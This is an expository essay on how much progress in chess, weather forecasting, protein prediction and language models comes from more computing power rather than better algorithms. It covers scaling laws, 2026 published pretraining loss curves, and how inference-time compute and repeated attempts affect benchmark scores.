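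A year later, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (Hippke, 2021) repeated the work using Stockfish's measured speed on old processors instead of the processors' general ratings. This moved the date to 1997. Ordinary PC programs of the time did not reach that level until about 2006, so better algorithms were worth roughly ten years of hardware. Stockfish needed to examine only about 100,000 positions per move. The dates are approximate, because Elo ratings for computers and people come from different pools of players, and Hippke estimated how fast the oldest machines would have run.

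The same experiment shows that extra compute helps less the more an engine already has. At the top of the range, cutting the search sixteenfold, from 17.5 million positions a move to 1.1 million, lowered the engine's strength by 97 points. At the bottom, an eightfold cut, from 34,000 positions to 4,300, lowered it by 813. Hippke played only 100 games for some of these steps, so the individual figures are noisy, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

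Hippke's *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) tests how far faster hardware can make up for an older engine's weaker algorithms. Hippke first planned to match Rebel, a leading program of the 1990s, against a current version of Stockfish on a modern machine. Stockfish won all 1,000 games, so the results could not show how much stronger it was. Hippke then matched the 2013 version of Stockfish against the 2021 version and found that the older one needed about 32 times the compute to play equally well. Good desktop processors had become only eight times faster in those years, enough to close between 30% and 50% of the gap, depending on the rating list. Better algorithms account for the rest, which is half or more of the gap, at least in games of 30 seconds or less, the only ones Hippke tried.

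### Ten times the compute for each step up

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, studied a longer period and gave hardware much more credit. They collected records of performance and compute in five fields and fitted a line relating performance to the logarithm of compute.

| Field | Gain that goes with ten times the compute | Share of the variation that compute accounts for |
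|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Temperature three days ahead (US forecasts) | error smaller by a third of a degree Fahrenheit | 94% |
| Protein structure | 6.7 points on a scale of 100 | 87% |
| Offshore oil exploration (BP) | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% |

Some of these rows are less reliable than others. Of around 200 papers on protein structure, only five gave enough detail to work out the compute. The oil figure comes from one company, because Thompson and colleagues dropped three others whose data were thin or implausible. It measures success after they removed a downward trend of 14 points a year as the easy wells ran out. Gains of this size also can't continue for long, since two of them would take a company's success rate from 14% to 100%.

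A more general difficulty is that programs improved during the same years in which computers got faster, so a fitted line's estimate of the effect of compute includes the effects of anything that rose alongside it. In chess the line leaves 12% for everything else, whereas Hippke attributed at least half to algorithms by comparing directly. The periods differ, but the difference in method probably explains much of the disagreement. Thompson and colleagues say that their figure for computing power includes the changes in algorithms needed to harness it. They argue that compute is a cause, because forecasters test whether longer runs give better forecasts before they buy a new machine. This is good evidence that compute helps, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from compute and how much from algorithms.

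Both sides of the dispute over hard problems can use these results. Sceptics can point to the logarithmic returns, as in the "intelligence fizzle". Taking one more degree off the error of a three-day temperature forecast would need about 1,000 times the compute. Defenders of brute force can reply that compute grew exponentially, so progress was steady for decades despite those returns. The capacity of American weather computers grew nearly a trillionfold between 1956 and 2017, and the three-day error fell from 5.8 degrees in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017. Thompson and colleagues worry that when computing power stops getting cheaper, each further step, which already takes ten times the compute, will also cost ten times as much money.

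Whether a logarithmic return is small also depends on its use. On the historical line, a chess player with 1,000 times the compute of a rival would be 726 Elo points stronger and would dominate, taking more than 98% of the score. But people kept rewriting the programs on that line to suit bigger machines. If one fixed program gains 14 Elo points per doubling, as Stockfish 8 did at the top of Hippke's range, a thousandfold advantage brings only about 140 points, or 69% of the score. The historical trend is therefore poor evidence for what more computing power can do alone, although chess may exaggerate the flattening because strong programs draw with each other so often.

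### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument for relying on computation in AI is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, which trains programs by trial and reward. From 70 years of research, Sutton concluded that general methods able to exploit more computation are the most effective in the end, "and by a large margin". In his account, researchers tend to work as if the available compute were fixed, so they build their own knowledge of the subject into their programs. This is satisfying and helps at first, but later it stops helping and can even hold back progress. The breakthrough comes from people who scaled up search or learning as computation got cheaper.

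Sutton's first example is chess, where Deep Blue won by massive search, dismaying experts who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. In Go, programs that learned by playing themselves overtook programs built on decades of handcrafted knowledge. In speech recognition, statistical models beat systems built on knowledge of phonemes and the shape of the vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and other features.

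Learning by self-play and statistical speech models were new algorithms, so none of this is an argument for brute force. They kept improving as people gave them more computation, while the handcrafted systems levelled off. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found a similar pattern in language models, where one network design's advantage over its predecessor grew with the training compute. Sutton's advice is to prefer new algorithms that keep improving with more computation, and it depends on compute continuing to get cheaper or more plentiful.

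The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied a week later in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that human ingenuity had only moved elsewhere. People designed the structure that lets successful image-labelling networks recognise an object anywhere in the frame. Making a network learn this too would multiply the computation by many orders of magnitude. People also choose the architecture and the training procedure, and they add knowledge to the data by labelling it. When they leave something out, the network can make mistakes. One network read a stop sign with bits of tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit. Brooks thought no person would do this, because people know that stop signs are red. He wanted researchers to count everything a solution requires, including electricity and human design work. The computers in a self-driving car needed about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain.

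Brooks is right that every success on Sutton's list needed clever people, and Sutton grants in his own essay that modern vision networks keep convolution, the built-in idea Brooks had in mind. But Sutton can accept most of this, because a little structure that saves computation at every scale is different from a large store of handwritten rules about chess. Brooks also warned that the cost of training had already put AI beyond universities and was not sustainable. He was half right, since universities did fall behind, but companies went on to spend far more and the systems kept improving.

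### Learned models in place of simulation

Protein structure prediction can look like a victory for computation or for algorithms, depending on what one compares. A protein is a chain of units that folds into a particular shape, and a moderate-sized one might have 10^300 possible configurations. In 2011 researchers at D. E. Shaw Research simulated the folding of twelve proteins atom by atom, none longer than 80 units, on a supercomputer built for such simulations. DeepMind instead trained AlphaFold 2 on about 170,000 structures that biologists had worked out in the laboratory. AlphaFold 2 predicts the final shape of a new protein, usually within minutes or hours on ordinary AI hardware. Its median score in the 2020 round of the field's main contest was about 92 out of 100.

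AlphaFold 2 uses a better algorithm that needs far less computation than simulating how a protein folds. But it uses a lot of computation for a prediction program. Compute varies 100,000-fold across the five programs in Thompson and colleagues' data, and AlphaFold 2 is near the top of that range. It also provides less information than a simulation, because it predicts the protein's final structure but not how the protein folds into it.

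Weather forecasting allows a clearer comparison because forecasters now run both kinds of model every day. A conventional model divides the atmosphere into cells and solves the equations of physics for each cell. Doubling the resolution takes about eight times the computation. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) shrank its cells from 210 kilometres across in 1979 to 9 kilometres in 2016. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that a detailed model with 1-kilometre cells would need 2,000 times as much computing power as existing models.

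A learned model is trained on decades of past weather and predicts the next state of the atmosphere directly from the current one. ECMWF put its learned model, the AIFS, into daily operation on 25 February 2025. ECMWF reports that the AIFS uses about 1,000 times less energy to make a forecast than the physics model and is up to 20% better on many measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones (ECMWF, 2025). A version that produces 51 slightly different forecasts at a time followed on 1 July. ECMWF's *AIFS ENS becomes operational* reports that this version beats its physics counterpart by up to 25% on some measures but does worse on others, such as temperatures high in the atmosphere.

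The American weather agency, NOAA, has also put AI weather models into operation. Intelligibberish's *NOAA's AI Weather Models Go Operational, Use 99% Less Computing Power* (2026) reports that they use 91% to 99% less computation, a reduction by a factor of 11 to 100, and that their forecasts stay useful for perhaps 18 to 24 hours longer.

These savings leave out training, which matters less the more forecasts the model makes. They also compare forecasts at different resolutions, since the 51-member AIFS works on a 31-kilometre grid and the physics model on a 9-kilometre one. By the eightfold rule, a physics model on the coarser grid would need about 40 times less computation, so a good part of a thousandfold saving could come from the grid. Energy is also a loose measure of computation, because the AIFS runs on graphics processors, which do more operations per joule. The AIFS also depends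 on physics models. ECMWF trained it on a reconstruction of past weather produced by a physics model, and a physics model still helps to turn each day's scattered measurements into the starting point for its forecast.

Even after these deductions, forecasters got better predictions on many measures while using far less computation per forecast. The line that Thompson and colleagues fitted to data up to 2017 does not indicate that this was possible.

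### What chaos takes away

Neither kind of model can forecast the weather indefinitely. The atmosphere is chaotic, which means that two nearly identical starting states grow apart exponentially. If an error doubles every d days, it grows from e to E in

d × log₂(E/e) days.

If the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, halving the starting error adds two days of useful forecast, and halving it again adds two more. Each extra day multiplies the precision needed, much as each extra bit in a cipher's key multiplies the work of breaking it by brute force.

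The real limit is stricter than this formula suggests. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz pointed out that small-scale errors grow faster than large ones. An error in the position of a thundercloud can double within an hour or so, then spread to larger weather systems. In the standard theory of turbulence, the time a swirl of air takes to change beyond recognition is proportional to the two-thirds power of its size, so each halving of the grid spacing adds only about 63% as much forecast time as the one before. If the next halving added one day, even an endless series of further halvings would add only about 1.7 more days in total. Meteorologists commonly put the limit for day-to-day weather forecasts at around two weeks.

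More computation cannot make up for missing measurements. Even a model with a finer grid needs measurements to start from, and weather stations, balloons and satellites sample the air unevenly. But computation can show how uncertain a forecast is. Forecasters run the model dozens of times from slightly different starting points and see how far the results spread. With a physics model, this can take 50 to 100 times as much computation as a single run. Learned models need much less, so a weather service can do many more runs and better estimate the chance of a rare storm.

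## Computing power and better methods in training AI models

Developers of language models can test a model directly by measuring how well it predicts text left out of its training. This score works for models of very different sizes, so developers can measure with unusual precision how much a model improves with more computation.

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The model's *loss*, also called log-perplexity, measures how well it predicts a text, and lower is better. To calculate it, developers take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave each correct token, then average the results. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) illustrates this with the sentence "I really like chocolate", where the calculation for "chocolate" uses the probability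 the model gave that word after the first three. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. *Pretraining* is the first stage of building a model, in which developers adjust its parameters, the numbers inside the network, to reduce the loss on an enormous amount of text.

### How loss falls as compute grows

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss falls smoothly as developers add parameters, training text or compute, and that each relationship is close to a power law. *Pretraining Scaling in Large Language Models*, a blog post on the history, gives the three formulas. Later versions add a floor, because nobody can predict text perfectly, however good the model. For compute C, the law then becomes

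L(C) = E + (C₀/C)^a,

where E is the floor, C₀ is a constant and the exponent a sets how fast the loss approaches the floor.

Suppose the floor is 1.7, the exponent is 0.15, and a first model has a loss of 2.7. The table shows what it takes to lower the loss in steps of 0.2.

| Loss | Distance above the floor | Compute, relative to the first model | Multiple needed for the latest step |
|---|---|---|---|
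| 2.7 | 1.0 | 1 | |
| 2.5 | 0.8 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| 2.3 | 0.6 | 30 | 6.8 |
| 2.1 | 0.4 | 450 | 15 |
| 1.9 | 0.2 | 46,000 | 102 |

No amount of compute can lower the loss to 1.7, the next step. In chess and weather forecasting, each step of improvement has historically taken the same multiple of compute. Here the multiple rises, because each step removes a larger share of the remaining reducible loss. Sceptics can cite this rise, but loss measures prediction, and the last few hundredths may matter more to a user than the first few tenths. This is because a model must learn the easy regularities of spelling and grammar before reasoning can lower its loss much further.

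The same compute can also go into a larger model or into more text. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, so a developer with a fixed budget who doubles the size of the model must halve the text. Kaplan's results favoured size. *Scaling Laws*, a set of online notes, describes how developers in 2020 and 2021 built ever larger models but trained nearly all of them on about 300 billion tokens. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models to check this, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and concluded that size and text should grow in equal proportion. They fitted the formula

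L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

for a model with N parameters trained on D tokens. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.99. Of the 0.30 above the floor, 0.25 comes from the term for data, so Gopher was short of text. Hoffmann's team then trained Chinchilla, which had a quarter of the parameters and nearly five times the text, on roughly the same compute. The formula gives 1.94, and Chinchilla did beat Gopher on most tests. A model half Chinchilla's size, trained on half its text, would have matched Gopher's loss with about 30% of Gopher's compute.

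### Better methods as extra compute

Rebalancing model size and training text was therefore equivalent to giving Gopher's developers 3.4 times the compute. Researchers call this factor a *compute-equivalent gain*. If an old method needs an amount C of compute to reach some loss, and a new one needs only C/f, the gain is f. *Effective compute* is the compute a developer uses multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a chosen starting date.

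Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of how a company might measure the gain from better training methods. The company trains one model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and newer methods in 2026. It calculates from the scaling curve for its 2025 methods that they would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the 2026 model. Physical compute tripled and efficiency improved 3.3-fold, so effective compute, the product of the two, rose tenfold. The calculation relies on extending the old curve beyond the largest training run made with the old methods.

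The best-known historical estimate, from 2024, is by Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI and several co-authors. They compared hundreds of published language models and estimated that training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, improving by a factor of roughly 2.5 each year. Physical compute grew by about seven orders of magnitude, so effective compute, the product of the two, grew by more than eleven. Measured in orders of magnitude, physical compute supplied about 60% of that growth and better methods about 40%.

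This estimate has the same weakness as the historical line for chess engines, which is that methods and compute improved together. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Whitfill, who argues that correcting for this could lower the estimate about tenfold. They also cite a more direct measurement from image recognition, where the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark network, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

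### Two changes that account for most of the gain

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions made up the factor of 22,000. They took a small modern language model, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. The components included the optimiser, which is the rule for updating parameters, and the method for telling the network where each token stands in the text. Most of the newer components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the move from an older network design, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7, but the gains partly overlap.

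Published estimates for inventions they did not test added less than another factor of ten. That left most of the 22,000 unexplained, at least for small models.

So Gundlach and colleagues looked for gains that grow with scale. Before 2017 the leading language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a text one token at a time and carry forward a running summary. Transformers, a design from Google researchers, compare each token directly with earlier ones and can process a whole passage in parallel during training. The team trained both kinds at a range of sizes. At a loss 3.4 above the floor, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer, and at 2.5 above, it needed 29 times as much. Extending the curves to the compute developers used in 2017 gives a gap of about 77 times.

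A gap that widens like this means the two designs have different exponents. If the loss above the floor falls as C^(−p) for the old design and as C^(−q) for the new one, the gain from switching grows as C^(q/p − 1). If q is 20% larger than p, every thousandfold increase in compute quadruples that gain. This is like replacing an n^3 method with an n^2 method, whereas using a better optimiser is like reducing the constant factor. When Gundlach and colleagues removed the main post-2017 components from the Transformer all at once, its exponent barely changed.

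The switch from Kaplan's balance of model size and training text to Hoffmann's also matters more at larger scale, because the two recommendations nearly agree for small models and differ more as models grow. Extrapolating all these results to 2023 levels of compute gives a total gain of 3,360 times over the LSTM.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
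| LSTM to Transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Kaplan's balance to Hoffmann's | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else counted | 2.6 times | 12% |

The shares are calculated from logarithms because the gains multiply. The two scale-dependent changes together make up 88%. The total still falls short of 22,000 by a factor of about 6.5.

These are extrapolations from very small models. The largest Transformer in the experiments had about 29 million parameters. Training a model of that size on 20 tokens per parameter takes about 10^17 FLOP, while outside estimates for GPT-4, released in 2023, are around 2 × 10^25. Over eight orders of magnitude, small errors in the exponents produce large errors in the gain. If q were 15% larger than p, the gain would grow 16-fold over that range, and if it were 25% larger, 100-fold. The comparison also assumes that somebody in 2023 would have spent a frontier budget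 on a plain one-layer LSTM, when in reality engineers would have improved the LSTM or nobody would have trained one that large. The finding that the gap widens looks solid because it appears in the measured range, but the figure of 352 is much less certain.

Even so, the experiments make "the rate of algorithmic progress" a slippery quantity. Measured against the LSTM, efficiency keeps improving for as long as developers buy more compute, even in years when nobody invents anything. Measured against the Transformer of 2017, much of that improvement vanishes. A university training small models got only a fraction of the benefit that the largest companies did from the same published design. (The same dependence would limit an AI trying to improve itself on a fixed stock of chips.)

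### The part played by data

Gundlach and colleagues mostly left out better training text. They thought it might be worth up to a factor of three, but considered that estimate too uncertain to include. Patel and Han (2026) measured the effect of better text in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building models and a public collection of text, then trained models with different combinations of the two. At 10^19 FLOP, newer text was worth a factor of 12.0 and newer recipes a factor of 3.7.

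The 2019 collection of training text held about nine billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. Collections from 2025 draw on the whole web, and some use a trained classifier to pick the pages most likely to improve a model. A model does better on text that resembles its training data, so Patel and Han could not fairly compare losses. They instead scored each model on ten fairly easy sets of questions. The scores were noisy, but the effects of text and recipe mostly added up, which suggests that the benefit of good text did not depend on a particular recipe.

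The figure of 3.7 is consistent with the small gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured for inventions after the Transformer. This agreement is reassuring because the two teams used different tests. Patel and Han nevertheless warn against dismissing work on model design. At large scale, training runs can fail because the updates become unstable or the chips run out of memory. Many inventions that save little compute in small models make it possible to train large ones, but experiments on small models capture almost none of this benefit.

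Their result for data may not carry over to large models either. A small model gains from carefully selected text because it has little capacity, but a large one can train on mediocre text and still learn from the good parts. Strict selection can even make a large model worse, because it can leave so little text that the developer has to repeat it many times.

### Measuring abilities instead of loss

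Loss does not measure the effects of training after pretraining, when developers teach the model to follow instructions and use reinforcement learning to make it better at tasks such as mathematics and programming. Tests of ability do measure these effects, but each test is useful only for a short time, because early models all fail it and later ones all pass.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined many tests into one scale. They gave every model m a capability C_m and every test b a difficulty D_b, and assumed that

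score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C_m − D_b))),

where α depends on the test. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. If two models never took the same test, others that took tests in common with both can connect them. Fitting the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests, Ho and colleagues found that the best models had improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. From the same scale they estimated gains in algorithmic efficiency that were "higher, but broadly consistent with prior work".

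One would expect a higher figure if methods outside pretraining count too. On this scale, GPT-4o reached 1.77, GPT-4.5, a much larger model that OpenAI released as a step up in pretraining, reached 2.09, and the reasoning model o3 reached 2.51. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that o3 and GPT-4o had about the same pretraining loss, and that much of the difference between them came from reinforcement learning. Some of o3's advantage also depends on the compute it uses for each answer.

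A single number for capability is a simplification. The Claude models in the data did better than the formula predicted on a programming test and worse on one involving images, so an efficiency estimate depends somewhat on which tests the scale includes.

### The loss curves published in late 2026

Until recently, outsiders had to guess how the largest models fitted these curves. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record, arguing that pretraining loss could serve as a shared measure for safety limits (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). The loss is measured on OpenAI's own code, which its models had not seen in training. *GPT 4.5*, notes on a conversation among OpenAI staff, quotes them as saying that this code was still their best test.

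overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists OpenAI's figures, which put the loss at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce major new results in mathematics. Converted to probabilities, these losses mean that GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token a probability of 37%, GPT-4 gave it 40%, and the third model gave it 47% (geometric averages). These seemingly small differences separate the first ChatGPT from AI that does research mathematics.

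In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the 13 models for the evaluation group METR and fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Before that date the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and afterwards by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. Going from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the earlier rate and just under one year at the later rate.

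Under a scaling law, if compute grows by the same factor every year, the gap between the loss and its floor shrinks by the same percentage every year, so the loss falls by less each year. The chart shows the reverse, so either something else changed in 2026 or the chart is misleading.

The chart may be misleading. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI switched to a different set of tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for it. The newer set cuts the same text into fewer, longer tokens. Each is harder to guess, which raises the loss per token even if the model is no worse. This could hide some progress between the two models and make the early part of the chart look too flat, but it would not produce a steep fall two years later. OpenAI also says the amount of test text is small. The researcher Toby Ord worries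 that the chart's shape may be an artefact, partly because recent models train more heavily on code and the test is made of code.

Evidence from other models makes Ord's worry about code less serious. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the losses of 19 models whose parameters anyone can download on code, web pages and a mixture of other text, all written after the models' training data ended. The results for the three kinds of text matched closely. The worry may still apply to OpenAI's chart, because OpenAI may have shifted towards code more sharply than the makers of these models.

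Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer. Loss falls over time at both companies, but the exact values are hard to compare because loss depends on the test text and on how the model divides it into tokens. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but points out that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning.

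Ivanov's data show how much this omission matters. Among models with the same pretraining loss, scores rose over time about half as fast as those of the best downloadable models overall. Improvements after pretraining therefore accounted for about half the progress in the best downloadable models, with an uncertainty range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov is unsure whether the same holds for the leading companies' unreleased methods.

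At OpenAI the share has varied over time. Mowshowitz reads the chart as showing little difference between the pretraining of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later training, except for GPT-4.5, because of its size. This may be why broad measures of capability show no kink in 2026 to match the one in loss. According to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers have offered another hypothesis, that models differ in how well they use longer answers.

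### Faster research or a delayed scale-up

Better methods would explain the steeper fall, especially if AI had begun to speed up the research. Pachocki expects something like this, and thinks a rapid series of advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027. But that forecast is weak evidence about what happened in February 2026.

In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong commenter gw offered a more ordinary explanation. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026 it released a model known as Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. GPT-6.2 followed five or six months later. Outsiders think the largest training runs take three or four months, so OpenAI would have had time to fix its problems, apply its accumulated research, and use the computers it had meanwhile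 acquired in one or more larger runs. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

Reports from the time support the idea of a stall. In December 2024 Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* noted that for a year the leading companies had released surprisingly strong small models, but no larger models dramatically better than earlier ones. Outside estimates of the computation used to train models in 2023 and 2024 range from 2 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, at most about five times GPT-4's. Anthropic said in early 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not count as a 10^26-FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

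Training methods can keep improving while loss stalls. A company that learns to train more efficiently can use the same compute to get a lower loss, or it can get the same loss from a model that is cheaper to run. If OpenAI mostly chose cheaper models in 2024 and 2025, its methods could have improved steadily while its loss hardly changed. When it went back to building larger models, several years of improvement would have appeared in the chart at once.

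The acceleration looks much milder when averaged over the whole period. In the roughly three and a half years after GPT-4 came out in March 2023, loss fell from 0.91 to about 0.76. That is about 0.043 a year, twice the rate before the break instead of seven times, so a good part of the sevenfold figure reflects how flat the curve was before the break. The delayed scale-up probably explains much of the kink, but gw's version of this explanation already includes two years of research, so it doesn't show that compute was the only cause. Research may also have sped up since the break. If OpenAI was only catching up, the fall in loss should slow once it has used up the backlog, while a lasting increase in the pace of research would keep the curve steep. The chart also includes an internal model, left out of METR's fit, with a lower loss than GPT-6.2, but a series of ever larger training runs would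 produce that as well.

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the fall in loss came from compute and how much from better methods, because OpenAI's chart gives dates but no amounts of compute. Raschka would like to see the loss plotted against training FLOP instead. Even estimating the gain in effective compute requires knowing the floor, the level that the loss approaches as compute grows, and OpenAI has not published it. With an exponent of 0.15 again, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 corresponds to about 7 times the effective compute if the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.3, about 21 times if it is 0.5, and about 300 times if it is 0.65.

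Even if companies published the compute they used, it would be hard to separate the gains from better methods and larger scale, because the gain from some methods depends on the scale at which they are used. In Davidson's invented example, the 2026 methods are 3.3 times as efficient as the 2025 methods at the larger 2026 budget but only 2.5 times as efficient at the 2025 budget, and both figures are correct. Fichte and colleagues found the same kind of interaction in SAT solvers by running every combination of old and new solvers and hardware. An AI company could make a similar comparison by training its newest methods at an older, smaller scale and reading the performance of its older methods from their scaling curve. Davidson wants companies to publish these comparisons.

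## What more computation buys when AI models are used

A company trains a model once, but people may then use it billions of times, and each use takes computation, called *inference compute*. Producing a token takes about two FLOP for each parameter the model uses, so a model that writes ten times as much before answering needs roughly ten times the compute. An agent that lacks the resources to train a better model can still use more compute on each question it asks the model it has.

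An AI model can use more computation in three main ways. It can reason for longer, writing out intermediate steps, running tools and correcting its own mistakes before it gives its answer. It can attempt the same task many times from scratch. Or many copies can divide the task among themselves, though any work that has to run in sequence limits the gain in speed (Amdahl's law).

Longer reasoning became a product in late 2024 with OpenAI's o1. According to *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, o1's accuracy on a school mathematics competition rose linearly with the logarithm of the compute it used, as in chess. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, notes that on some science and mathematics tests a model without this kind of reasoning would have needed ten times the training compute to do as well.

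### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

When p is small, this is very close to 1 − e^(−kp), so the result depends only on k multiplied by p.

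| Chance of success per attempt | 10 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 1,000,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 65% | practically certain | practically certain |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 63% | practically certain |
| 1 in a million | 0.001% | 0.1% | 63% |

If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, a thousand attempts give a better-than-even chance of succeeding at least once. If each has a one-in-a-million chance, a thousand attempts give only about a one-in-a-thousand chance. When the chance per attempt is this small, a better model that raises it tenfold helps about as much as making ten times as many attempts.

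The formula predicts too high a score when it is applied to the average of many tasks. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of half the tasks in a test and no chance of solving the rest. Its average score is 25%, so the formula predicts that ten attempts would solve 94% of the tasks. They would actually solve just under 50%, and even a million attempts could not raise the score above 50%. On real tests, a model's chance of success varies widely from task to task, so its score keeps rising slowly with more attempts. AlphaCode, a DeepMind system for programming contests, solved over 15% of problems with 1,000 tries at each and over 30% with a million. If every problem had been equally hard, a system that solved 15% with 1,000 tries would have solved practically all of them with a million.

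### Why the attempts need a check

A thousand attempts that include one right answer are useless to someone who cannot tell which answer is right. Choosing the most common answer works only if the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one, which is unlikely when each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of being right.

An imperfect check may not be enough either. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer but also accepts 1% of the wrong ones. If the chance p that an attempt is right is one in a thousand, a thousand attempts yield on average one right answer and ten wrong ones that pass, so an accepted answer is right only about 9% of the time. Making more attempts doesn't improve this, because the right and wrong answers that pass increase in the same proportion. For accepted answers to be reliable, the checker has to accept wrong answers at a rate well below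 p.

Computer-checked proofs meet this standard. A proof checker such as Lean tests every step of a formal proof and almost never accepts a false one, so a model can fail a million times and waste only computation. Human experts can check proofs too, but slowly. OpenAI (2026) had outside mathematicians check its model's disproof of an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős, on how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Those mathematicians could not have read a million failed attempts. Software tests are fast but incomplete, since a program can pass every test and still be wrong. For a business strategy or political advice, the only check may be another opinion, or events several years later.

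*Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (2025) argues mathematically that methods that include a check on answers gain more from extra compute than methods that don't, and that the gap widens as the budget grows. Its experiments with small models on mathematics problems support this. The same difference may affect the pace of AI progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that reasoning models have improved two to three times as fast as other models, but mostly on measures of mathematics and programming, where a computer can mark the answers. Such tasks also make it easier for companies to train models, so inference compute doesn't account for all of the faster progress.

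### Scores at larger budgets

The most careful measurements come from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, with far larger computing budgets than testers normally allow. The models could submit up to 999 answers in a run. The last column below shows the average gain per doubling of the budget.

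| Test | Increase in budget (tokens) | Gain (percentage points) | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
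| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

TerminalBench scores changed little, but the budget also grew little, so the result is weak evidence that more computation doesn't help there. On HealthBench, using 600 times the tokens raised the score by only a third of a point, so more computation barely helps, at least with this set-up. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it is based on only 12 problems and the gain varied greatly between models.

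These scores are also somewhat generous. McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as solved if any of its answers was right, even when the model didn't know which. In half the runs, the model learned after each answer whether it was correct. With this feedback, answers after the first raised the score on Humanity's Last Exam by 25.2 points, compared with 9.3 points when the model had to judge its answers itself.

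Splitting a fixed budget among ten separate runs raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, again counting a question as correct if any run answered it correctly. On the software tests and FrontierMath, splitting added only three to six points, and only near the largest budgets, because a run with too few tokens stops before it makes useful progress. Newer models gained less from splitting, and on FrontierMath the three newest did worse with ten short runs than with one long one.

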